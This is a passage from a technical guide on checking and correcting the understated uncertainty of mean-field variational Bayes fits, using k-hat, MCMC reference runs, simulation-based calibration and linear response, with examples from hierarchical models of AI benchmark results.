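Variational software normally stops when the evidence lower bound stops rising, which shows only that the optimiser has finished or stalled. In the example with ten passages, the centred and non-centred fits both reach the highest bound their families allow, yet both report standard errors that are too small. The evaluator can't see how far either bound lies below log p(y). Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, point out that the bound has no interpretable scale, so no particular value means the approximation is good.

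Knowing the gap would not show whether an interval is right either. As the equal-correlation example showed, the gap per unknown can vanish while every variance is badly wrong. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, prove that a variance can be badly wrong despite a small gap even with a single unknown. If the posterior is a t-distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, its variance is 21. A standard normal approximation has a variance of 1, but the divergence is below 0.12.

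Comparing the bounds of two fits is more informative, but Yao and colleagues warn that the log density can contain an unknown constant that changes with the parametrisation. An evaluator who compares the bounds of the centred and non-centred forms should therefore check that the program keeps every constant term in both.

Predictive accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an interval is wrong. Yao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with increasingly correlated inputs. The mean-field approximation got worse, but its predictions for new data improved because the prediction task became easier.

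### Slow convergence

The cheapest warning sign is the number of updates the fit needed. For coordinate ascent, Goplerud and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this number is tied to the uncertainty quantification fraction (UQF), the share of variance kept for the worst combination of unknowns. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that picks one of U blocks at random for each update. After t rounds of U updates,

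expected remaining gap ≤ (1 − UQF/U)^(Ut) × starting gap

where the gap is the distance between the current bound and the best one the family allows. The number of rounds needed is therefore proportional to 1/UQF. The theorem also gives a lower limit: from some starting points, the gap shrinks no faster than the same expression with the exponent doubled. A poor approximation is therefore slow to find, and a good one is quick. Correlation between the blocks causes both problems, and both are worst along the direction in which the blocks vary together.

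The ten-passage example can be split into two blocks, the overall mean and the passage effects. The theorem then guarantees that about 9 rounds are enough on average to reduce the gap by a factor of 100 in the centred form, and about 25 in the non-centred form. With 20 questions per passage, the non-centred figure rises to about 85. A slow fit is also easy to stop too early, because at the 85-round rate, a round that raises the bound by only 0.01 can leave a gap of almost 0.2.

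The theorem applies to coordinate ascent on normal posteriors. With ADVI, slow convergence may come from the step size or the optimiser instead of correlation, and fast convergence is no evidence that the intervals are right.

### Importance weights and k-hat

The next check needs only a few thousand evaluations of the log joint density, which take seconds for a small evaluation. It asks how much the draws from q would have to be reweighted to represent the posterior. Yao and colleagues proposed it as a test of variational fits, and it has four steps:

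1. Draw S sets of values for all the unknowns from q, for example 4,000.
2. For each draw z, calculate the importance ratio r = p(z, y) / q(z).
3. Take the largest ratios. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, which is 189 of 4,000 draws.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these ratios. Its estimated shape parameter is k-hat.

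The unknown constant p(y) scales every ratio equally, so it doesn't affect the shape. A large k-hat means that a few draws have very large ratios, because q puts far less probability than the posterior does in some region. Formally, the average of r^α is finite only for powers α below 1/k.

Yao and colleagues treat a k-hat below 0.5 as good, 0.5 to 0.7 as imperfect but usable, and above 0.7 as a sign that the approximation is unreliable. Vehtari and colleagues later made the upper threshold depend on the number of draws:

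threshold = the smaller of 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) and 0.7

The threshold for k is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. A reliable reweighted estimate needs roughly 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws. That is about 2,000 at k = 0.7 and 100,000 at k = 0.8, so taking more draws soon becomes impractical once k exceeds the threshold.

For a normal posterior and a normal approximation, k has a simple meaning. Consider a direction in which q has a fraction u of the true variance. If z is a standard normal draw, the ratio in that direction is proportional to exp((1 − u)z²/2), and the average of its power α is finite only if α is below 1/(1 − u). The direction with the smallest u determines the result, so

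k = 1 − UQF

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 therefore correspond to keeping 50% and 30% of the variance of the worst combination. For the ten passages:

| Questions per passage | Form | k | Coverage for the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Non-centred | 0.83 | 73% |
| 5 | Centred | 0.56 | 89% |
| 20 | Non-centred | 0.95 | 47% |
| 20 | Centred | 0.32 | 94% |

With 4,000 draws, k-hat has a standard error of roughly 0.1 and tends to slightly underestimate k, so k-hat for the fit in the first row could fall on either side of 0.7.

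The check can also show that the optimiser stopped too soon. When Yao and colleagues ran ADVI on a linear regression with 100 coefficients, k-hat was 0.61 under a strict stopping rule and 4.4 under the default 1% rule. K-hat can also help an evaluator choose between the centred and non-centred forms of a model. For the eight-schools problem, it fell from 1.00 to 0.64 after they switched to the non-centred form.

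### What a good or bad k-hat leaves open

Intervals can be wrong even when k-hat is low. If the posterior is normal and k = 0.7, the nominal 95% interval for some combination of unknowns can contain only 72% of the posterior probability. The check can also miss intervals that are too wide, because the ratios stay bounded in directions where q is wider than the posterior. In the centred eight-schools fit, ADVI overstated the spread between schools and made the intervals for all eight school effects too wide. The separate k-hat values that Yao and colleagues calculated for each effect were misleadingly small.

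The check can also miss a whole region of the posterior. Suppose 80% of the probability lies in one narrow peak and 20% in another, and q matches the larger peak exactly. Every draw then has the same ratio, so k-hat does not reveal the missing 20%. Starting the optimiser from several widely separated points may reveal the second peak.

Huggins and colleagues criticise k-hat more broadly because it measures whether q is a good source of draws for reweighting, not whether q is a good approximation. They fitted a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients by minimising a divergence that favours wide approximations. The fit had a k-hat of 0.34, although it missed the correlation entirely. The criticism applies less to ordinary mean-field fits, which minimise KL(q‖p). On the same regression, that method gave a k-hat of 0.92, and its standard deviations were indeed far too small. Huggins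 and colleagues propose guaranteed limits on the error instead, but these can be very loose. For one eight-schools fit, the limit on the error in the standard deviations was 15, while the actual error was 0.03.

The usefulness of k-hat for models with many unknowns is also disputed. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to supernovae, repeats a warning that the diagnostic gets worse as unknowns are added. It also reports that k-hat was not effective for judging its distance estimates. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that k-hat generally rose as a regression grew from 2 to 50 coefficients.

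Vehtari and colleagues argue that the rise in k-hat is accurate. They approximated a normal distribution by a t-distribution with the same variances, in 1 to 1,024 dimensions. By 128 dimensions, only a few of 10,000 draws had any practical weight, and k-hat correctly indicated that reweighting would fail. But the example also supports the critics' practical complaint, because every variance was right even when reweighting failed. Small mismatches in many unknowns add up to a large mismatch in the joint distribution, but an evaluator usually reports only one or two quantities.

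The earlier example with four AI models and 30 shared items also has a high k-hat (0.93), yet its mean-field interval for the gap between two AI models is exactly right. A high k-hat is therefore a reason to check the reported quantity directly.

### A reference run with MCMC

The most direct check is to fit the same model to the same data with MCMC, which typically takes seconds or minutes for a few dozen items. Both fits should use the same priors, because otherwise the priors could cause a difference between the intervals. The parametrisations can differ, so an evaluator can use the non-centred form for MCMC and the centred form for the mean-field fit.

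The MCMC run must first pass its own checks. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of fitting methods for regression, lists three common ones:

- **R-hat below 1.01.** R-hat compares the variation between several independently started chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when all the chains have settled on the same distribution. The evaluator should use the split version, which cuts each chain in half. In one illustration, two chains drifted in opposite directions and the classic R-hat was 1, while the split version was 1.56.
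- **An effective sample size above 400.** The draws should be worth at least 400 independent ones.
- **No unresolved divergent transitions.** These are steps in which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's numerical approximation breaks down. They can leave part of the posterior underexplored, such as the narrow neck of a funnel.

For each draw from either method, the evaluator should then calculate the quantities that the evaluation will report, such as the accuracy over new passages, the accuracy over the tested passages or the gap between two AI models. The comparison should cover their standard deviations, the ends of their 95% intervals and the probability of exceeding any policy threshold. Comparing only the posterior means is a weak test, because mean-field often gets them right when the widths are wrong. The evaluator should also compare the standard deviation between passages, because an overconfident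 estimate of it shortens the interval for the overall mean.

Random error in the MCMC run can hide small discrepancies. For a roughly normal posterior, an effective sample size of N gives the standard deviation a relative error of about 1/√(2N), or 3.5% when N is 400. At that size, the non-centred fit's standard error of 5.9 points in the ten-passage example would be clearly too small, since the correct value is 10.5. The 6% shortfall in the Rasch example with a Normal(0, 1) prior on difficulty would be hard to distinguish from noise, but increasing the effective sample size to 4,000 reduces the relative error to about 1%.

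Once the reference run has passed its checks, an evaluator can use its interval instead of the mean-field one, so comparing the two intervals is most useful when the evaluator will fit the same design many times. For example, in an evaluation with early stopping, the evaluator could run MCMC after an early batch, a middle batch and the last batch. One comparison is not enough, because the share of variance that mean-field loses changes as trials accumulate.

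### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration needs far more fits, but an evaluator can run it before testing any AI model. It relies on a property of exact Bayesian inference. If the true values come from the prior and the data come from the model, the truth is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the posterior. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) turns this property into a test based on ranks. For ten passages with five questions each, the steps are:

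1. Draw the overall level μ and the standard deviation between passages from their priors, such as Normal(0, 1.5) and Exponential(1). Flat priors won't work, because nobody can draw from them.
2. Draw ten passage effects, and use them to simulate 50 right-or-wrong answers.
3. Fit the mean-field approximation to these answers, with the same settings as in the real analysis.
4. Draw 99 values of the reported quantity from the approximation and count how many fall below its true value. This rank is between 0 and 99.
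5. Repeat the first four steps 1,000 times and plot the ranks in ten equal bins.

With exact posteriors, each bin should hold about 100 ranks, and a given bin will hold between about 76 and 124 of them 99% of the time. If the intervals are too narrow, the true value falls in the tails of the posterior too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. A histogram that slopes to one side indicates a biased estimate.

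The shape can differ between quantities from the same fit. For the non-centred form, with normal scores, known variances and a very wide normal prior on the mean, the expected counts are:

| Quantity | Lowest and highest bins | Two middle bins |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over new passages | 235 each | 57 each |
| Average over the ten tested passages | 48 each | 129 each |
| Gap between two tested passages | 100 each | 100 each |

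An evaluator who checked only the gap between passages would conclude that the fit was fine. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) makes the general point that the errors the method can detect depend on which quantities the evaluator checks.

Smaller errors take more simulations to detect. For the non-centred mean, 100 simulations would usually be enough to show the U shape. The centred form puts only about 145 of 1,000 ranks in each outer bin, so it needs closer to the full 1,000. At five seconds per fit, 1,000 fits take about 83 minutes on one machine.

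Yao and colleagues caution that the result is an average over all the data sets the prior can produce. In a cancer data set with 7,129 genetic measurements, one coefficient passed their test for bias even though the mean-field fit to the real data badly underestimated it. The evaluator can make the test more relevant by keeping only simulated evaluations that resemble the real one, for example those with 20 to 30 correct answers. Exact posteriors still give uniform ranks within any such subset, so the histogram can be read the same way.

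The standard procedure also can't detect a fault in the statistical model, because the same model generates the data and analyses them. A model that wrongly leaves out cluster effects would pass even though its intervals are too short. To test for that error, the evaluator can simulate answers with cluster effects and fit the model that leaves them out.

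## How can the lost correlation be put back?

An evaluator can fit a family of distributions that includes correlations, or keep the mean-field fit and correct its variances afterwards. In the example with ten passages of five questions each and known variances, the correct standard error for the overall mean is 10.5 percentage points. Mean-field gives 5.9 or 8.7 points, depending on how the model represents the passages. The full-covariance, partially factorised, linear-response and Laplace methods below all give 10.5. They differ in how much computation they need and how well they work when the posterior isn't normal.

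### One normal distribution with every correlation

The most direct repair replaces the independent normal factors with a joint normal distribution. A draw then has the form

z = m + Rε

where R is a lower-triangular matrix and ε contains independent standard normal draws. The covariance matrix of z is RRᵀ. For two abilities with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the rows of R are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The second ability is then its mean plus 0.8ε₁ + 0.6ε₂, and it is correlated with the first because both contain ε₁. The evidence lower bound becomes

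ELBO(m, R) = E_ε[ log p(m + Rε, y) ] + Σ log R_kk + constant

If the posterior is normal, the best fit is exact.

The model with 40 items and 54 unknowns needs 1,485 variances and covariances, compared with 54 variances for mean-field. These take only about 12 kilobytes to store, but finding the best values is harder because the optimiser must estimate 1,485 slopes from the same noisy draws. This is probably why Stan's version of this method gave worse posterior means than mean-field in the tests described earlier.

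Reusing a single set of draws at every step removes the noise, so standard optimisers can maximise the bound precisely. But Giordano, Ingram and Broderick (2023) prove in *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective* that this fails for a joint normal distribution when there are fewer draws than unknowns. The draws leave at least one direction unexplored. Stretching the distribution in that direction increases the second term of the bound without changing the first, so the bound has no maximum.

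Their default of 30 draws would therefore fail for 54 unknowns, which require at least 54 draws. Classical theory suggests that the number of draws may have to grow with the square of the number of unknowns, to about 2,900. With 40 items, 2,900 draws require only 116,000 data terms each time the bound is computed, which is practical for a small evaluation.

### Letting some unknowns depend on others

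Partial factorisation restores only the correlations that matter most. For the ten passages, one version lets each passage's deviation cⱼ depend on the overall mean μ:

q(μ, c) = q(μ) × q(c₁ | μ) × … × q(c₁₀ | μ)

This approximation is exact when the scores are normal and the variances are known, because the deviations are then independent of each other once μ is fixed. If μ rises by one point, the best estimate of each deviation falls by 0.68 points, so the predicted score for a passage rises by only 0.32. The data therefore constrain μ only 32% as strongly as they would if the deviations stayed fixed. This raises the variance of μ from the mean-field value of 0.0035 to the correct value, 0.0035/0.32 = 0.011. The fit needs 32 numbers, compared with 22 for mean-field and 77 for a joint normal distribution.

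Goplerud and colleagues reverse the direction. Their approximation lets the overall mean depend on the cluster effects:

q(μ, c) = q(c) × q(μ | c)

They chose this direction because it also works when a model has several sets of effects that cross, such as AI models and items. It is also exact in the ten-passage example, but only if q(c) keeps the ten deviations in one block. If a program also treated the deviations as independent, the standard error would be 7.8 points. The first version doesn't need the deviations to be in one block.

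### Theorems 3 and 4: AI models crossed with items

Theorem 2 of Goplerud and colleagues showed how badly mean-field can understate the worst combination of unknowns. Their Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result when the overall mean depends on two sets of effects, and the sets are independent of each other. It assumes that every group in a set has the same number of observations. In the notation of Theorem 2, the uncertainty quantification fraction is

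UQF = 1 − √( λ R₁ R₂ ), where R_s = nD / (G_s T_s + nD)

The new quantity λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on which AI models attempted which items. Imagine walking from an AI model to a random item it attempted, and from there to a random AI model that attempted that item. If one such step erases all trace of the starting point, λ is 0. If the walk can never leave a subset of the AI models, λ is 1. (Formally, λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of step probabilities.)

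When every AI model attempts every item, λ is 0 and the fraction is 1, so the approximation does not understate any variance. In the earlier example with four AI models and 30 shared items, the fraction under mean-field was at most 0.07. Letting only the overall mean depend on the other unknowns would raise it to 1.

The benefit shrinks if the AI models take different tests. Suppose two of the four AI models attempt half of the items and the other two attempt the rest. Then λ is 1, and the fraction is 0.33 if the AI models' levels have a standard deviation of 10 points.

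Theorem 4 covers large tables with many gaps. If each AI model attempts d₁ items, each item has answers from d₂ AI models, and the pairings are otherwise random, then as the table grows

UQF ≥ 1 − √( 1/√d₁ + 1/√d₂ ) − (an arbitrarily small amount)

For d₁ = 1,000 and d₂ = 100, the lower limit is about 0.64. With the variances from the 30-item example, the fully factorised fraction is at most 0.003 by Theorem 2. But Theorem 4 is about large tables, so it gives no guarantee for an evaluation with 40 items.

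### Items inside passages

When effects are nested, restoring only the overall mean's correlations can leave other standard errors too small. Suppose the ten-passage model also gives each question its own deviation, with a variance of 0.1, and leaves 0.075 for variation between trials. Each question belongs to only one passage, so λ is 1. If the approximation lets only the overall mean depend on the other effects, the mean's standard error is still correct at 10.5 points. But the standard error for the gap between two passages is 15.8 points when it should be 21.8, because the approximation treats passage effects as independent of the question effects inside them.

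Goplerud and colleagues advise moving an effect into the dependent group whenever other effects are nested inside it. In this example, the overall mean and the passage effects would depend on the question effects, which leaves only one independent block and makes the fit exact when the variances are known. The same approach works for the model with 54 unknowns. The overall mean, two domain effects and eight cluster effects go into the dependent group, and the 40 item effects form the remaining block.

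The computation per step grows with the cube of the size of the dependent group but only linearly with the number of other effects. For a dependent group of 11, the cubic term is negligible. Even putting all 51 effects in the group would take little computation, so an evaluator with a few dozen items has little reason to leave any out.

Partial factorisation saves time on large models. The most complex of the nine voter-turnout models had 139 effects in the dependent group and 3,720 others. Partial factorisation took about 1.5 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for a fit that kept all the effects together. The two were similarly accurate for estimates of turnout by state, measured by how much their distributions overlapped with those from MCMC. For individual types of voter, partial factorisation was less reliable in the three most complex models, mostly for types with very few observations.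 In models with interactions, the fraction was much lower when the advice on nesting was ignored and only the overall coefficients were in the dependent group.

These methods are less suitable for small tests with right-or-wrong answers because of their auxiliary unknowns. ADVI and Pathfinder both did better on the smaller simulated problems, even against the version that kept all the effects together. Pathfinder fits a normal distribution with a limited set of correlations. A joint normal fit without auxiliary unknowns may therefore be a better choice for a test with a few dozen items.

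### Which effects to keep together

A simpler option is to group some unknowns into one block and treat the blocks as independent. Menictas and colleagues compare three ways to do this for crossed effects, and name Rasch analysis of test results as one application. Restriction I puts the overall coefficients, the larger set of effects and the smaller set in separate blocks. Restriction II puts the coefficients and the larger set in one block, and restriction III puts all three in one block.

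The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, under the three restrictions for four AI models and 30 items. The item variance is 0.15, the residual variance is 0.10, and the AI models' levels have a standard deviation of 10 points. Restriction III is exact because the variances are known.

| Quantity | Restriction I | Restriction II | Restriction III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of one AI model | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
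| Gap between two AI models | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Average level of the four | 3.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Mean over new AI models | 2.9 | 7.6 | 9.1 |

Restriction II does well on the first three rows because it groups the overall mean with the item effects, which are the main source of shared uncertainty. Two of its intervals are slightly too wide because it ignores the negative correlation between the overall mean and the AI models' effects.

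An evaluator who can join the mean to only one set should choose the items, whichever set is larger. Joining it to the larger set saves computation but can be the wrong choice for an evaluation. With 100 AI models and 30 items, the AI models are the larger set, so restriction II separates the items from the mean, and the standard error for one AI model's level is 5.0 points instead of 8.7.

Restriction III remains efficient when the smaller set is moderate in size, because its storage and computation then grow only linearly with the size of the larger set. A smaller set of four AI models or 40 items is well within that range. The algorithms assume normally distributed scores, so they would need to be extended to handle right-or-wrong answers.

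### Linear response: watching the fitted means move

Linear response keeps the mean-field fit and recovers the covariances from it. Mean-field often gets the means right, and the way the means react to a small change in the posterior contains the missing information. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* develops the method from an identity that holds for exact posteriors. Multiply the posterior density by exp(tθ₁) and rescale it, which tilts it towards higher values of θ₁. At t = 0,

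- the rate at which the mean of θ₁ changes with t is the variance of θ₁
- the rate at which the mean of θ₂ changes with t is the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Linear response applies the same tilt to the mean-field problem and measures how the fitted means change. For the two abilities with a correlation of 0.8, tilting adds a single term to the earlier coordinate ascent updates:

m₁ = 1 + 0.8(m₂ − 2) + 0.36t

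m₂ = 2 + 0.8(m₁ − 1)

The direct effect on m₁ is 0.36t, which corresponds to the mean-field variance of 0.36. But a higher m₁ raises m₂, which raises m₁ again by 0.64 times the first change, and so on. The total is

0.36t × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …) = t

so the variance is 1, as it should be. Since m₂ changes by 0.8t, the covariance is 0.8. The mean-field family can't represent this correlation, but the fitted means still respond to it.

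In practice, a program doesn't have to refit the model. Let η be the numbers that define q, such as its means and standard deviations, and let g be the quantities to report. The covariance estimate is

Cov(g) ≈ J H⁻¹ Jᵀ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of KL(q‖p) with respect to η, and J is the matrix of first derivatives of E_q[g]. For a normal posterior, the part of H that concerns the means is the precision matrix, so inverting it gives the exact covariance matrix. With 54 unknowns, H has 108 rows and columns, and a computer can invert it almost instantly.

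The estimate is good only if the fitted means are accurate and stay accurate when the posterior is tilted. The same paper tests this on 61,895 advertising clicks from 5,000 advertisers, with a yes-or-no outcome for each click. The model has the same structure as a model of an evaluation with right-or-wrong answers in clusters. The table shows posterior standard deviations.

| Unknown | MCMC | Mean-field | Linear response |
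|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.223 | 0.016 | 0.192 |
| Effect of one measured variable | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Effect of one advertiser | 0.663 | 0.605 | 0.649 |
| Precision of the advertiser effects | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

Mean-field captured only 7% of the standard deviation of the overall mean, and linear response recovered most of the rest. The remaining gap of 14% may be noise, because the MCMC draws for that unknown were equivalent to only about 28 independent draws. Linear response did fail in the last row, where its estimate was nearly twice the correct value. The method's main condition did not hold there, because the precision was 0.82 under mean-field and 0.89 under MCMC, a difference of almost four posterior standard deviations.

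On four medium-sized models from Stan's example collection, linear response matched MCMC more closely than mean-field or the Laplace approximation did, and it ran about five times faster than MCMC. It misjudged some standard deviations in an ecology model, where the mean-field means were also somewhat inaccurate.

An evaluator can also check the mean-field standard deviations without running MCMC, by comparing them with the linear-response ones. A large difference is a warning that the mean-field ones are wrong.

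### Linear response with a fixed set of draws

The formula assumes that the optimiser has reached the exact optimum. Standard ADVI never quite does, because it uses new random draws at every step. Giordano and colleagues solve this problem by reusing one set of 30 draws throughout the optimisation. This works for mean-field but fails for a joint normal distribution, a larger family that can stretch in directions the draws don't cover.

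For a normal posterior, Giordano and colleagues prove that the resulting linear-response covariances are exact whatever the draws, but the fitted means depend on the draws. In the ten-passage example, the non-centred fit has a mean-field standard deviation of 5.9 points, so using 30 draws adds a random error of about 5.9/√30 = 1.1 points to the estimated mean. This error is small compared with the correct standard error of 10.5 points, and using four times as many draws would halve it. They also give a formula for estimating this error after the fit, so an evaluator can check whether 30 draws are enough.

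Giordano and colleagues tested the method on 53 textbook regression models and four larger models. It was typically faster than standard ADVI and gave more accurate uncertainties. The textbook models, which have between 2 and 176 unknowns, are closest in size to a small evaluation. MCMC took a median of 39 seconds on these models, and the researchers acknowledge that many of them arguably don't need variational inference.

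### A correct variance is not yet a correct interval

Linear response gives a standard deviation, which the analyst still has to turn into an interval. For the AI model that answers all ten items correctly, linear response raises the standard deviation on the logit scale from 1.10 to about 1.27, close to the exact 1.32, even though there is only one unknown and therefore no correlation to restore.

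But a normal interval with this standard deviation runs from 59% to 99.5%, while the exact interval is 71.5% to 99.8%. The uncorrected interval, 67% to 99.3%, is closer. The additional spread belongs in the long upper tail, but a symmetric interval puts half of it at the lower end. Any method that ends with a normal curve has the same limitation, including a joint normal fit.

### The Laplace approximation

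The Laplace approximation finds the most probable combination of values and centers a normal distribution there, using the inverse of the log density's curvature as the covariance matrix. It includes every correlation and takes little more computation than finding the peak. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* shows that this is a special case of linear response in which q is a single point.

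The Laplace approximation relies on the curvature at the posterior's peak, which in a hierarchical model can lie deep in the neck of the funnel. The curvature there is a poor guide to the rest of the posterior. On three of the four Stan models, the approximation failed numerically and gave no usable covariance matrix.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies the method to a neural network that estimates abilities and item parameters from benchmark results, using data on 12 AI models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. It treats only ability and difficulty as uncertain. Each item's discrimination, guessing rate and maximum success rate stay fixed at their estimates, because letting discrimination and difficulty vary together gave poor predictions.

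Mandujano Reyes checked calibration on 5,000 held-out answers by comparing predicted probabilities with the share of correct answers. The average discrepancy was 0.05 to 0.07 when ability varied, about 0.08 when difficulty varied, and 0.18 to 0.26 when difficulty and discrimination varied together. This tests predictions for single answers, so it doesn't show whether a 95% interval for ability contains the true ability 95% of the time.

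With a threshold of 95% posterior probability, the method could not separate 64 of the 66 pairs of AI models. The intervals look far too wide. A quarter of the AI models had estimated abilities of −1.6 or lower and a quarter had 3.5 or higher, so at least nine pairs had gaps of more than five logits. At least seven of those pairs were among the 64, so the posterior standard deviation of their gaps must have been more than three logits, which is hard to reconcile with tests of up to 29,309 items. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the leaderboard can't rank these AI models.

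The method doesn't restore the correlation between abilities and difficulties either. It fits the uncertainty in the abilities with the item parameters held fixed, and vice versa. Mandujano Reyes also tried a single joint fit, but it predicted the held-out answers less well.

### When the spread is uncertain

Some unknowns depend on each other without being correlated. In the funnel, a larger spread between clusters allows cluster effects further from zero in both directions, so each effect still averages zero and is uncorrelated with the spread. With no data, the best joint normal approximation to the funnel is therefore identical to the mean-field one and understates the uncertainty about the spread just as much.

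This also affects the overall mean. In the earlier example with five passages of 18 questions each, the approximation treated only the spread as independent, yet its interval for the mean was about a third too short. Partial factorisation and restriction III would do no better. Linear response would not help either, because the passages are the same size. The fitted mean is therefore the plain average of their results whatever the spread is, and tilting the posterior reveals no link between the mean and the spread.

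Letting the other unknowns depend on the spread restores the correlation. An evaluator can choose, say, 50 plausible values for the spread, fit the overall mean and passage effects for each one, and average the 50 results, weighting each by how well that value predicts the data and by its prior probability. With normal sampling errors, the only error comes from using a limited set of values for the spread. For right-or-wrong answers, each fit is still an approximation, but the average can have thicker tails than a single normal distribution.

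### What no repair supplies

All of these methods are designed to approximate the posterior of the analyst's statistical model more closely. If the analyst modelled the 50 questions as unrelated, there is no correlation to put back, and the full-covariance, partially factorised and linear-response methods all return the mean-field standard error of 7.1 points instead of 10.5.

The evaluator has to add the missing cluster effect to the model. Miller's clustered standard error can reveal the omission without a new Bayesian fit. In this example it would typically be about 10 points, clearly above 7.1, although with only ten passages it varies considerably between data sets. Calculating it requires knowing which questions belong together. If nobody has recorded the groups, the evaluator must first identify them, for example from the questions' sources or similar wording.
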